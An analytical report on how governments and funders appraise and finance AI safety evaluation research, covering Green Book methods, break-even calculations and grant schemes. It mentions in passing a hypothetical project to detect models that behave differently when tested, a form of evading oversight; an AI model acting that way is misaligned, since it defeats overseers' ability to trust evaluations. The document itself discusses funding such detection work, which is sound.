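Under the Green Book, a project takes its objectives from the programme it belongs to and doesn't have to justify them again. If Project A belongs to a programme on the dangers of downloadable models, its makers shouldn't need to spend half their application arguing that those models are dangerous.

The Green Book gives the example of a railway extension to a new town. The programme's business case establishes that the town needs a railway, so officials appraising the signalling only compare signalling systems. They don't credit the signals with a share of the railway's benefits, because signals are useless without track.

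Some evaluation research is like the signalling. Project C's detection method could make every other test in a programme more trustworthy, and any split of the programme's benefits between C and those tests would be artificial. The funder should instead ask whether C is the best way to get such a method.

This arrangement depends on someone having made a good case for the programme. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) found that business cases typically address how best to carry out a project, not whether it is the right project. If a minister announces an AI testing programme without much analysis, applicants can justify every project in it by citing a need that nobody has established. Applicants should be able to read the programme's business case before relying on it.

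### Benefit-cost ratios after the 2025 review

The review responded mainly to complaints that the government's appraisal methods held back investment outside London and the south-east of England. It found that officials were putting too much weight on the benefit-cost ratio (BCR), the value of a proposal's benefits divided by its costs, and this finding also matters for research.

The 2026 Green Book tells officials not to reject a proposal because its benefit-cost ratio (BCR) is below a threshold such as two. Even a proposal with a BCR below one may be good value if it has large benefits that nobody can express in money, although it should face rigorous scrutiny. The guidance gives national security as an example, which could help many applicants who want to test AI models for hacking or weapons-related abilities.

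Officials still calculate the ratio, along with two other measures. Net present social value is benefits minus costs. Return on public sector cost takes the benefits, subtracts the costs that fall on others, and divides the result by the cost to the public sector. Ignoring discounting, the three projects look like this:

| Project | Benefits | Total cost | Grant | Net value | BCR | Return on public sector cost |
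|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £6m | £2m | £2m | £4m | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| B | £3.5m | £2m | £1m | £1.5m | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| C | £4m | £1m | £0.5m | £3m | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Project B looks reasonable here, although its grant would probably achieve almost nothing. If B goes ahead anyway, its net value is £1.5m with or without the grant. The £1m moves from taxpayers to the provider, so officials count it as a cost to one and an equal benefit to the other, and they leave out the economic cost of raising the money. Officials can see the waste only by comparing the proposal with "business as usual", the Green Book's term for the counterfactual.

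The ratio can also depend on how officials count harm. Suppose that publishing Project A's tasks helped some attackers and caused £0.5m of harm. The BCR would be 2.4 if officials counted the harm as a cost and 2.75 if they subtracted it from the benefits, although the net value would be £3.5m either way.

The Green Book also rules out using these measures to compare proposals that have different objectives, so C's higher ratio is a reason to choose it over A only if both serve the same objective. This rule is sensible, but a funder with £2m left still has to choose. The decision then depends on the programme's priorities, which is another reason to settle them before inviting applications.

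It is too early to know whether officials will behave differently. A 2020 review also criticised weak strategic cases, and HM Treasury strengthened its guidance and training afterwards. Five years later, it was still hearing that complaint. Without a threshold, officials have more discretion, which can help a weak project as well as a good one.

### Grant, contract, laboratory or legal duty

A funder that has only considered giving a grant hasn't shown that a grant is the best option. In an options appraisal, officials draw up a long list of ways to meet the objective, discard those that can't work, and compare a short list of about five in detail. The short list should include business as usual and a "do minimum" option that only just meets the objective. For Project A, business as usual includes the testing AISI already does on some downloadable models.

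| Option | Advantage for Project A | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Grant to outside researchers | They can try unusual methods and publish freely | Officials have less control over quality |
| Contract for a specified suite | Officials choose the harms and models it covers | Officials need to know enough to specify it well |
| Government laboratory | It can use secret information and doesn't depend on developers | It needs scarce staff and does little for outside testers |
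| Legal duty on developers | Developers pay, and know their models best | They have a reason to write easy tests |

Officials have to count what a duty costs businesses, even if it costs the government little beyond enforcement. If four developers each spent £1m building their own evaluation suite, society would pay £4m for something a single £2m grant could have provided for all of them.

When benefits are hard to express in money, officials can use cost-effectiveness analysis, which measures output in some other unit and compares its cost. Suppose a university offers 200 checked tasks for £2m and a government laboratory offers 240 for £3m. The university charges £10,000 per task and the laboratory £12,500. However, the laboratory's extra 40 tasks cost £1m, or £25,000 each, so the funder should ask whether they are worth that much.

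(The Green Book's name for its measure is "net present unit cost", but its formula divides the benefits by the cost. The university therefore scores 100 tasks per million pounds and the laboratory 80, and the higher figure is better.)

This kind of analysis can't correct for a bad choice of unit. If models solve all 200 of the university's tasks within a month, funding a laboratory that produced 50 harder tasks might have been a better use of the money.

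### Who should develop which tests

In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues offer a more specific way to choose. They describe four routes: a government institute develops the test itself, the institute develops it jointly with contractors, the institute or a company funds outsiders to develop it independently, or an AI company develops it. AISI and SpecterOps took the joint route with Zero Energy.

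Thurnherr and colleagues refer to nine criteria for choosing between these routes, of which they number eight. Four concern the risk:

- the expertise needed to understand it
- whether the work needs secret information
- how urgent the test is
- whether the developer of the test has good reasons to prevent the harm

The others concern the method:

- how much access to the model it needs
- what it costs
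- what technical skills it requires
- how easily someone else can check that the test works

Their worked examples also rate how uncertain the risk is and how far testing methods have been standardised.

They then sort possible developers in two steps, first excluding anyone who lacks the necessary expertise, access, clearance or money, and then choosing the most suitable of the rest. In the second step, the government should consider which developer would be quickest and whether that developer is independent enough given the danger. If not, it should consider whether a public body could detect a test that doesn't work, and how long that would take.

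| Test | What decides the matter | Suggested route |
|---|---|---|
| Can a model give detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons? Testers have deep access to it | Secret information, extensive access and great potential harm | Government institute |
| Does a model help people towards a biological weapon using unclassified information? Testers compare people with and without its help | Expertise matters more than access, and the risk is uncertain | Several funded outside groups, and perhaps a duty on companies |
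| Can a model help with cyberattacks? Testers only send it requests and read its answers | Expertise exists in and outside government, and most information isn't secret | Several funded outside groups, and perhaps a duty on companies |

The reasoning is useful mostly because it splits AI safety testing into jobs with different requirements. A funder that always gives grants will struggle with the first test in the table, and a funder that does everything itself will waste effort on the third.

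Project A fits the grant route, since its researchers can download the models and publish what they find. However, Thurnherr and colleagues point out that users can retrain a downloadable model for harmful purposes, so misuse testers need to be able to retrain it too. Before the model's release, only its developer can give them that access. Project C is harder to place because its researchers may need to study models' internal workings, which would favour working with developers despite their conflict of interest.

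Thurnherr and colleagues base part of their argument on nine case studies of auditing in other industries, where public bodies were more involved in high-risk areas with sensitive information. The case studies show what governments have done, which is not necessarily what worked best. The criteria also have no weights, so they don't settle cases where a test is both urgent, which favours a company, and dangerous to get wrong, which favours the state. Some of the fifteen authors worked for organisations that develop tests and could receive such grants, although others worked in government or universities.

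They also suggest options that need little or no grant money. A government could accredit testers, publish guidance on which tests it wants, take on some of the testers' legal liability, or negotiate access to models on their behalf. Any of these might help Project B more than the £1m it wants. They think funding and liability cover will be most useful over the next two to four years, after which governments could mostly oversee a private market. This puts a time limit on the financial case, but the limit doesn't suit Project A, which will have no sales however mature the market becomes.

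### How wrong the estimate can be

Nobody can measure Project A's £4.8m public benefit very precisely, but officials can calculate a switching value, the value an assumption must reach before the proposal stops being worth its cost.

Project A costs £2m and is worth £1.2m to firms, so the public benefit has to be at least £0.8m to cover the rest of the cost. This is 83% below the original estimate of £4.8m. An official who doubts that estimate may still be confident that the true value is more than £0.8m.

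Analysts usually calculate switching values by changing one assumption at a time, which can make a proposal look safer than it is. If the suite cost £3m and firms gained only £0.6m, the public benefit would have to be at least £2.4m to cover the cost, so it could fall by only half from its estimate.

Break-even analysis asks the same question of a proposal whose main benefit is preventing some harm. Let $C$ be the project's cost, $B_f$ its benefit to firms and $L$ the loss if the harm occurs. The project breaks even if it reduces the probability of the harm by

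$$\Delta p=\frac{C-B_f}{L}$$

For a harm that would cost £1bn, Project A has to reduce the probability by £0.8m ÷ £1bn, or 0.08 percentage points. A loss of that size is plausible. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated that the 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the UK economy £1.9bn. This estimate is not evidence of how often AI will cause such attacks.

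A reduction of 0.08 points sounds tiny, but whether it is achievable depends on how likely the harm was to begin with:

| Chance of the harm without Project A | Share of that risk the project must remove |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 80% |
| 0.05% | More than all of it |

Breaking the reduction into steps also lets people argue about each figure separately. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a downloadable model will cause the £1bn loss while the suite is in use. The tests have a 50% chance of revealing the danger, there is a 20% chance that somebody then acts in time, and their action has a 40% chance of preventing the loss. Multiplying these made-up figures gives a reduction of exactly 0.08 percentage points, so the project just breaks even. The weakest step is getting somebody to act, so £100,000 spent on warning network defenders might achieve more than another batch of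 tasks.

Under the Green Book, officials should judge whether a switching value is likely "based on past evidence". They can do that fairly well for the cost of writing tasks, and to some extent for whether defenders respond to warnings. They have much less evidence for the most important figure, the chance of a serious AI accident.

### A $10 billion research programme

In March 2026, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, used break-even analysis to assess a much larger proposal, a $10bn US research programme on AI trustworthiness. They asked whether it could be worthwhile across a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026).

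A $10bn programme would be large for this field. The US government spent about $3.3bn on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. But the sum is much smaller relative to the possible losses. The programme would break even if it reduced the probability of a single $1tn disaster by one percentage point. For a $100bn disaster, the reduction would have to be ten points, which would be hard for research to achieve.

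The harm from AI may come from many accidents rather than a single disaster. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a later RAND paper, Jackson (2026) argues that frequent accidents could use up much of what countries gain from AI. He cites earlier work with David Frelinger that drew analogies to cyberattacks, accidents and natural disasters, and described plausible AI incidents costing from millions of dollars to billions or more.

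Suppose such accidents cost the United States $20bn a year for ten years. Ignoring discounting, the programme would break even if it prevented 5% of the $200bn total. If its research took five years to produce anything useful, it would have to prevent 10% of the remaining $100bn. These targets are much easier to check than a small change in the odds of one catastrophe, because people can track whether accidents become less common or less expensive.

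Jackson also gives a reason to expect less from testing. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, whatever safety devices people add. If no test could prevent 60% of the losses, a programme that had to avoid 5% of all losses would have to avoid 12.5% of the preventable ones. Part of the $10bn might then do more good if spent on limiting damage and recovering quickly, so those options belong on the long list.

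Jackson's most striking result is that a country with accident costs 5% lower can overtake one that gets the same benefits from AI and started earlier. For example, if both gain $100bn a year, and accidents cost the earlier starter $102bn and the later one $96.9bn, the earlier starter loses $2bn a year while the later one gains $3.1bn. The figure to compare with the cost of achieving this reduction is the $5.1bn saved each year, although the change from a loss to a gain looks larger. Jackson presents his scenarios as hypothetical, and they aren't evidence of how likely accidents are or whether research would reduce their cost by 5%.

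### Very large imagined losses

Break-even analysis can justify almost any sum if the imagined harm is large enough. If Project A might help to prevent a £10tn catastrophe, it only has to reduce the probability by one in 12.5 million to break even. Even if the suite cost £800m and had no other benefits, a reduction of one in 12,500 would be enough. Nobody could show that the suite, a rival suite or an international conference wouldn't achieve this.

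Nobody could show that it would achieve this either. Publishing the tasks might help an attacker, or give users false confidence in a model that passed. If the loss is £10tn, increasing its probability by one in 12.5 million would cancel the project's benefit, and no evidence is precise enough to distinguish an increase of that size from a reduction.

Economists had a similar argument about climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman showed that the expected loss can be infinite if extreme outcomes are sufficiently likely. The estimate then depends heavily on where the analyst caps the loss. William Nordhaus replied that this result holds only under special conditions. But even a finite loss can dominate a calculation if nobody has a good estimate of its probability.

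Defenders of break-even analysis reply that it exposes the assumption behind the decision. They are right when people can judge that assumption, and the method can then count against spending. John Mueller and Mark Stewart used it in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011) to assess the increase in American homeland security spending after the attacks of September 2001. They calculated that, to justify its cost, the extra spending would have to prevent more than four attacks a day roughly like the one attempted in Times Square in 2010. Most readers can see that this is implausible without knowing the exact probability of an attack.

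The reply is much weaker for a reduction of one in 12.5 million. The assumption is stated openly, but nobody can assess it.

A funder could set the size of the loss, at £1bn for example, and require every applicant to use that figure. Applicants would estimate the chance of the harm without their project and the share of that risk they expect to remove, with evidence for each estimate. An applicant who thinks the loss would be far greater could submit a second calculation, but should still explain clearly how the project would prevent it.

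Breaking even is also a low standard, since it only shows that a project is better than spending nothing. If another team could reduce the same risk by the same amount for £1m, Project A would still break even at £2m, but the funder should choose the other team.

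## How existing AI safety funds choose projects

Grant panels seldom have good enough data to compare how much risk each team would remove per pound, so they judge proposals mainly on quality and fit with the fund's priorities. The schemes that support AI safety research differ more in who may lead a project and how much of its cost they cover than in these criteria. Those rules can exclude a good project before reviewers assess its scientific merit.

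### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund alignment research, which studies how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks* lists benchmark design and evaluation as one of the project's priorities, alongside cryptography, computational complexity and cognitive science.

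AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of the winning projects. LawZero, a non-profit, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI, and researchers at Stanford are working on a more predictable way to train models. None of these projects tests whether a particular model is dangerous, so not all of the fund's budget counts as money for evaluation research.

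The money comes from an unusually mixed group:

- **Public bodies:** AISI, UK Research and Innovation, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services
- **Charities, research institutes and investors:** the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy

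AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes a two-stage process open to applicants from universities, non-profits and companies in any country. Applicants first fill in a form, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the deliverables and timetable, and 200 on the budget. AISI then gives each shortlisted applicant a "research sponsor", who spends about four weeks helping to improve the proposal. A panel that excludes the sponsors assesses the improved proposal.

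AISI's *How to apply* sets out five criteria:

1. **Relevance:** the project addresses a well-defined problem within the fund's priorities.
2. **Feasibility:** the plan is realistic for the time and money available.
3. **Innovation:** the work goes beyond incremental improvements.
4. **Actionability:** there are clear outputs and a plan for getting them to people who can use them.
5. **Capacity:** the team has the necessary expertise, and its budget is reasonable.

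AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. At most about one in 13 applicants succeeded, compared with six in ten of those shortlisted. More than nine in ten of the rejected applicants had completed only the short form.

Using two stages saves applicants a lot of work. If the short form takes three days and a full application takes 20, the two stages take applicants about 4,400 days in total, compared with 16,000 if everyone wrote a full application. But reviewers then have to make most of the decision from the short form, and AISI's timetable allowed one week to assess the forms. Two reviewers spending half an hour each on 800 forms would need 800 hours, a full week's work for 20 people.

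AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) states that an application must pass all five criteria. If a panel wrongly fails sound projects on each criterion 10% of the time, and those mistakes are independent, only 59% of sound projects will pass all five. A fund that adds up scores can accept a sound project despite one low score, but it can also accept a pointless project because the team is strong.

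The innovation criterion is an awkward fit for evaluation research because replacing tasks that models have already learned is almost by definition an incremental improvement. Project A's developers might therefore get funding to build their test suite but not to maintain it.

None of the five criteria mentions market failure or sales. The closest thing to an additionality test is in the budget section of the short form, where AISI asks applicants to explain why their organisation needs financial help to do the research. Funders in the coalition may also score applications by their own criteria, which AISI's guidance doesn't list, so an applicant could meet every published criterion and still be rejected for a reason it couldn't have anticipated.

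The field is small, so experts and applicants overlap. LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, sits on the fund's advisory board. AISI had said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage and that a selection board would make the final decisions.

### The £27m and the second round

Official statements use £27m for both the total funding available and the amount awarded in the first round. When AISI announced the 60 awards in February 2026, it put the total funding available at £27m, the original £15m plus £12m of new money. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* also gives £27m as the amount the fund would make available, including £5.6m from OpenAI. But by August, the fund's website, AISI's *The Alignment Project*, stated that the first round had awarded over £27m to over 60 projects.

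The February statements are the better evidence for the size of the fund, but neither gives the total awarded. The later claim could still be true, since it would mean an average award of about £450,000, well within the fund's normal range of £50,000 to £1m. Until AISI publishes the individual amounts, it is safest to describe this as a £27m fund that has supported about 60 projects.

AISI also promised in February that a second round would open in the summer. By August it had not opened, and AISI thought it unlikely that it would run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. If the first round used up the £27m, a second would have needed new money. Researchers had been told that they could revise and resubmit failed proposals, but this is of little use without a date for the next round.

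### What a grant pays for

The Alignment Project covers 100% of eligible costs. AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* lists salaries, minor equipment, computing and travel as eligible, and lets applicants add 20% of their labour costs for overheads without further paperwork. It excludes contingency, staff training and equipment for long-term use. It also excludes activities that are "fully funded elsewhere", a simple way to avoid the most obvious cases of paying for work that would happen anyway. AISI normally pays each month for work already done, so a small team may have to fund its first month's salaries itself.

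AISI recommends 4 to 6 months for the projects it funds directly, and the coalition recommends 6 to 24 months for projects in general. AISI's own simulated company network took five months to build, so the shorter grants could cover building a test but hardly any of the time it stays useful.

Grant recipients own the intellectual property they create, but the coalition gets a free, worldwide licence to use it and can pass that right to others. Whether recipients can publish or sell their results depends on the project and the funder. Most of the public value of Projects A and C depends on publication, so their researchers should settle these terms before they sign.

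The fund may invest in companies in exchange for a share of the business, whereas it would give universities and non-profits a grant. Investment would be a sensible way to support a profitable testing firm such as Project B's provider, because the funder would share in the profit. However, B's service runs existing tests, so it would probably fail on relevance and innovation. Project C fits the fund much better because it concerns models that behave differently when tested, and its £0.5m grant is within the normal range. Project A needs £2m, twice the normal maximum, although the coalition may consider larger awards.

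### AISI's smaller grants

The Challenge Fund offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project for work on AI security, such as preventing misuse and protecting critical systems. It was open from March to August 2025. The UK government described it as a £5m programme, enough for 25 maximum-size grants. Applicants could come from any country but had to be researchers at universities, research bodies or non-profits.

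AISI's *Grants* sets an additionality test by asking for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". It also asks for a clear pathway to impact. The journalist Dan Raywood reported a slightly weaker version of the test, in which assessors give priority to innovations that would not happen without support. Under that version, an excellent project that a charity would probably fund might still win, whereas a strict requirement should favour a good project with no other backer.

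The payment terms could also affect who applies. In one listing, AISI planned to pay at the end of the project, after approving a final report, with earlier payments possible in some cases. But on its own website, AISI promised monthly payments. A group that can finance £200,000 of work for six months is probably among the applicants that need the grant least, so payment at the end works against the additionality test.

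The Systemic Safety Grants, AISI's first grant scheme, concern the effects of AI on systems such as hospitals, financial markets and energy grids, so they are a poor match for a test of one model's abilities. AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 awards of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4m in total. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) provides for a second phase of funding after these seed grants. This staging lets a funder see some results before committing a larger sum, and it would suit a new testing method well.

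### A competition that universities cannot lead

In 2026, Innovate UK, the government's agency for business innovation, offered at least £4.5m for new benchmarks and the data behind them through its *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets* competition. Projects had to cost £500,000 to £750,000 and last 6 to 12 months. The themes were health and advanced materials, so the competition had little to do with safety and focused on evaluating useful abilities, such as predicting how a new material will behave.

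Only a British business or a research and technology organisation (a body that does applied research, often for industry) could lead a project. At least one small or medium-sized firm had to claim part of the grant, and universities could join but not lead. Small firms could claim up to 70% of their costs, medium-sized firms 60% and large firms 50%. Together, universities and other research organisations doing non-commercial work could account for no more than 20% of the project's costs.

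Three Innovate UK assessors score an applicant's answers to ten questions. One question is about the size and structure of the market, another is about how the applicant will profit, and a third is about intellectual property and how the applicant will stay ahead of competitors. Innovate UK also refuses projects that don't quantify their market or produce defensible intellectual property.

It does examine additionality more closely than AISI. Another scored question asks applicants which other investors they have approached, why those investors weren't suitable, and what the project would look like without public money. Applicants therefore have to forecast healthy sales in one answer and explain in another why nobody will invest. Some can do both honestly, particularly young firms that investors find hard to judge. Others have an incentive to exaggerate their commercial prospects in the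 first answer and play them down in the second.

Projects A and C would fail on the themes alone. But suppose a ministry ran an AI safety competition under the same rules, with a higher limit on project size. A university that wanted to build Project A would need a business or an RTO to lead it, and could do at most £0.4m of the £2m of work. If small firms did the other £1.6m, they could claim £1.12m of it. The grant would total £1.52m, and the firms would have to find the remaining £0.48m for a product with no sales.

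Project A's makers might be able to raise the £0.48m by changing the product. Innovate UK requires an open benchmark but lets the partners license the full dataset, so the makers could publish 40 tasks and sell access to another 160. Raising the money from firms looks feasible because they value the suite at £1.2m, and the hidden tasks would stay useful for longer. But a volunteer checking a new open-weight model would have only the 40 public tasks, which the model's developer may well have trained on.

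Project C would change even more. Its researchers plan to publish their method, which is hard to reconcile with a question about staying ahead of competitors. A developer leading the project would have good reason to keep the method secret. In the earlier example, secrecy cut C's benefit to the public from £2.5m to £1m, so the rule about who leads could reduce that benefit by more than the entire grant.

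These rules suit Innovate UK's purpose, which is to help the British AI industry grow. The requirement to include a smaller firm also fits the evidence that grants change the behaviour of small firms most. But neither the purpose nor the evidence is a reason to stop universities from leading work that nobody intends to sell. In a sister competition, *Frontier AI Discovery*, Innovate UK lets research organisations and charities apply on their own.

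### Paying in full for open results

The Sovereign AI Fund's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme* (2026), another British scheme, handles the difference between Projects A and B more neatly. Its first round had £9m for datasets and automated laboratories that AI start-ups and researchers could share. Any UK-registered organisation, including a university, could lead a project.

The programme can pay up to 100% of the cost if the creator won't exploit the asset commercially and gives everyone open access to it. Commercial projects ordinarily get up to 50%, or up to 70% if the project wouldn't go ahead at a lower rate, the applicant asks for the minimum necessary, and the asset brings wide benefits to others. Applicants therefore have to argue that they need the extra 20 percentage points, which is where a funder would otherwise be most likely to overpay.

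A published set of test tasks might count as a dataset, and assurance is one of the programme's focus areas. Project A's £2m is within the permitted £1m to £9m. The programme exists to provide critical inputs for British start-ups, and it would be harder to show that tests of downloadable models are such an input.

ARIA also pays the full cost of the projects it funds. Under its *Safeguarded AI TA2 Phase 1 Proposal Guidelines* (2025), applicants may contribute their own money, which ARIA welcomes where it would make the work better or faster. Keeping contributions optional avoids the problem with compulsory matching, which favours projects that could have raised private money anyway.

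The UK's AI Assurance Innovation Fund is closer to Project B. The government announced it in September 2025 as part of a plan to develop the market for independent checks on AI. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) gives the fund's budget as £11m, for research, pilots, prototypes and new methods, with a focus on highly capable AI systems. The entry gives no award criteria, so an applicant can't tell from it whether the fund will favour published methods or saleable products. This matters because the fund aims both to grow the assurance market and to improve methods, and a firm can help grow the market by keeping its methods to itself.

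### Europe and North America

The European Commission buys some of this work directly. In 2025, its AI Office issued a tender worth about €9m for technical help with assessing general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. A tender is a purchase, so bidders don't have to show that they need the money. The Commission specifies the work it wants and compares the bids.

Horizon Europe gives grants. A typical project needs at least three organisations from three different countries, and a university can lead it. Reviewers score excellence, impact, and the quality of the plan for carrying out the work, each out of five. A proposal normally needs at least three on each criterion and ten in total. Research projects can receive 100% of their eligible costs, while companies in projects closer to the market normally receive up to 70%. Applicants must plan how they will use and share their results, but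 the plan doesn't have to involve selling anything. The organisations that produce the results own them.

Project A would suit these terms quite well, apart from the delay. Horizon Europe allows up to eight months between the application deadline and the signed grant agreement, and the project's tests may be useful for only 18 months.

The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026), which surveys what other governments fund, reports that in July 2026 the European Commission promised a European capacity for testing AI models, along with research support through Horizon Europe and a related programme. The Commission had not decided whether any of this money would go to independent researchers or all of it to regulators' own testing and practical security work.

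In the United States, CAISI tests models itself and doesn't fund outside research. Universities rely mainly on the National Science Foundation (NSF), whose budget has come under pressure. The NSF has long judged proposals on intellectual merit and "broader impacts", meaning benefits to society. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, typically considers scientific merit, contribution to its mission, and cost. Neither set of criteria requires applicants to discuss the market.

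Canada's AI safety institute, launched in 2024, has a research programme of about C$27m. Separately, the country's research council and its signals intelligence agency jointly fund multi-year projects on robust and secure AI, worth several million dollars each. The work is unclassified, and the researchers can publish it.

Other governments have mostly kept the work in-house or avoided grants. Germany and Japan have set up or approved institutes to test models, but these don't pay outside researchers. Italy has set aside up to €1bn to invest in AI and cybersecurity companies as venture capital. An investor needs a return, so Projects A and C would get nothing from a scheme like Italy's, however good they were.

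### A joint plan for evidence on cyberattacks

The Paris Peace Forum conducted its survey to support its own proposal. It and the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA consulted researchers and funders in ten countries about AI-enabled cyberattacks. In July 2026, the two organizations proposed that governments and charities agree on a list of research priorities and fund them together.

Researchers said that grant panels judged their work too applied for research funding and too immature for funds that pay for practical use. Many funds also specialise in either AI safety or cybersecurity, so a project that combines the two can be a poor fit for both. Project A could easily have this problem if its tests covered hacking. An AI safety panel might find the attacks routine, while a security panel might not see why the model's behaviour was interesting.

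Slow funding was another complaint. An American charity said it needs about five months at best to get from a call for proposals to the first payment. AISI estimated in early 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would roughly double while the charity processed its grants and more than triple during the eight months that Horizon Europe allows.

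Faster decisions wouldn't necessarily be worse, because slow panels aren't very consistent either. The Paris Peace Forum cites a study of American medical research grants in which reviewers of the same application agreed hardly more often than chance would predict. The Forum suggests remedies including drawing lots among good proposals, reserving some money for risky projects, and treating strong disagreement between reviewers as a sign of promise. The last needs care, since reviewers can also disagree because a proposal is badly written.

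According to the white paper, spending on AI capabilities is about 400 times spending on AI safety and security research. The safety figure includes only charitable funding and omits spending by governments and AI developers, so the ratio overstates the gap by an unknown amount.

A better argument for acting together is that most G7 countries don't fund this research and rely on evidence that others have paid for. They have the same reason to wait for one another as the three developers in Project C. Depending on a few funders is also risky. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, a fund it had financed shut down after committing about $30m to AI safety in nine months, and the researchers it supported suddenly lost their funding.

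The proposed remedy is weaker than the diagnosis because each funder would keep its own mandate, with no common fund or specified sum of money. A government that now waits for others to pay could endorse the shared priorities and still wait. The Alignment Project went further because its members committed money as well as agreeing on a subject. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) planned to present first results at its meeting on 10 and 11 November.

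### The main schemes compared

| | Alignment Project | Challenge Fund | Innovate UK benchmarks | Strategic Assets | Horizon Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may lead | Universities, non-profits and firms in any country | Universities, research bodies and non-profits in any country | A British business or RTO | Any organisation registered in the UK | Usually any member of a group from three countries |
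| Public contribution | 100% of eligible costs | £50,000 to £200,000 | 50–70% for firms | 100% if open, 50–70% if commercial | 100% for research, 70% for firms nearer the market |
| Plan for using the results | Yes, sales not needed | Yes, sales not needed | Yes, with customers and profits | Yes, with access for others | Yes, sales not needed |
| Additionality | Applicants explain why they need the money | Required in the call | One scored question | Required for more than 50% on the commercial track | Not a criterion |
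| Scoring | Pass all five criteria | Call gives no scores | Assessors' scores added together | At least 4 out of 5 on four criteria, then strategic fit | At least 3 out of 5 on three criteria and 10 in total |
| Owner of the results | Recipient, with a licence for the funders | Call doesn't specify | Partners, who must be able to protect them | Summary doesn't specify | Whoever produces them |

Competition for funding is strong, whatever a fund's rules. Innovate UK told applicants to expect about a 10% chance of success. The developers' own AI Safety Fund included the evaluation of AI agents in its calls for proposals. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the fund chose 11 grantees from more than 100 proposals and gave them over $5m in total.

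### Who argues that the market has failed

Under the UK government's guidance, a funder can justify public money once for a whole programme, without justifying it again for each project. The schemes in the table follow only the project-level part of this guidance, since none asks applicants to prove a market failure. They judge projects on quality and fit, and consider additionality to varying degrees.

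In its call on the government's grants website, AISI's *The Alignment Project* argues that today's methods for training and controlling AI probably won't be good enough for future systems, and says the fund was set up to help close the gap. This is an argument that the research is needed, but it doesn't explain why developers with billions in revenue won't do it themselves. The government's business case may well explain this, but applicants and taxpayers can't learn it from the call.

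When OpenAI joined the fund, Mia Glaese, a vice-president at the company, said that no organisation working alone would solve the hardest problems and that the field needs independent teams testing different approaches. This is roughly an argument from co-ordination failure, made by one of the firms whose spending is in question.

Leaving market failure out of the application form saves a lot of effort, because applicants would all give much the same answer. If each of the Alignment Project's 800 applicants had spent two days on a question about market failure, they would have used 1,600 working days, or about seven years of one person's time.

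But an argument for funding a programme doesn't apply equally to every project in it. Alignment research as a whole may be a public good even if a particular project produces a tool that three developers would buy. A panel that judges only quality would readily fund Project C and might never ask whether its beneficiaries could pay for it. That question is more delicate when some of those beneficiaries also contribute to the fund.

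Reviewers can also tell little from a proposal's quality about who else might fund it. AISI encouraged people who had failed to win its Systemic Safety or Challenge Fund grants to apply to the Alignment Project. This was good advice, but it means that the same proposal can go through several funds, and each may assume the work won't happen without its grant. AISI requires applicants to declare any co-funding. It could also ask them to list the other funders they have applied to, which would take a few minutes.

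AISI could wait until the second stage to ask a fuller question about what applicants would do without the grant. If the 101 shortlisted applicants had each spent half a day on it, the total would have been about 50 days. AISI could also check the answers, because it turned down 41 of those applicants after helping them to improve their proposals. It could email the 41 to ask whether they had gone ahead with other money, which would give a rough estimate of the fund's deadweight.

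## Applying the criteria to open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it without telling the developer. A funder can therefore get such a model tested without negotiating with anybody, but is also more likely to pay for a test that somebody else was about to run. Between August and November 2026, at least four organisations tested the hacking abilities of the same model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai. AISI can email its rejected applicants to find out whether their projects went ahead, but nobody could compile a list of everyone planning to test an open-weight model.

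### What changes once the weights are public

Testers don't need the developer's permission or a contract to evaluate an open-weight model. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers GLM-5.3's predecessor, staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers. Z.ai therefore couldn't refuse the evaluation, set conditions or see the questions. Staff also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that their setup worked.

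Open weights remove most of the market power that the developer of a closed model has over its testers. On its own, this slightly weakens the case for public money, because private testers can start work as easily as public ones. Money that would have gone on negotiating access can go on computing power instead. Project C's researchers could study an open-weight model's internal workings without a developer's help, but they would still have to show that their method worked on closed models.

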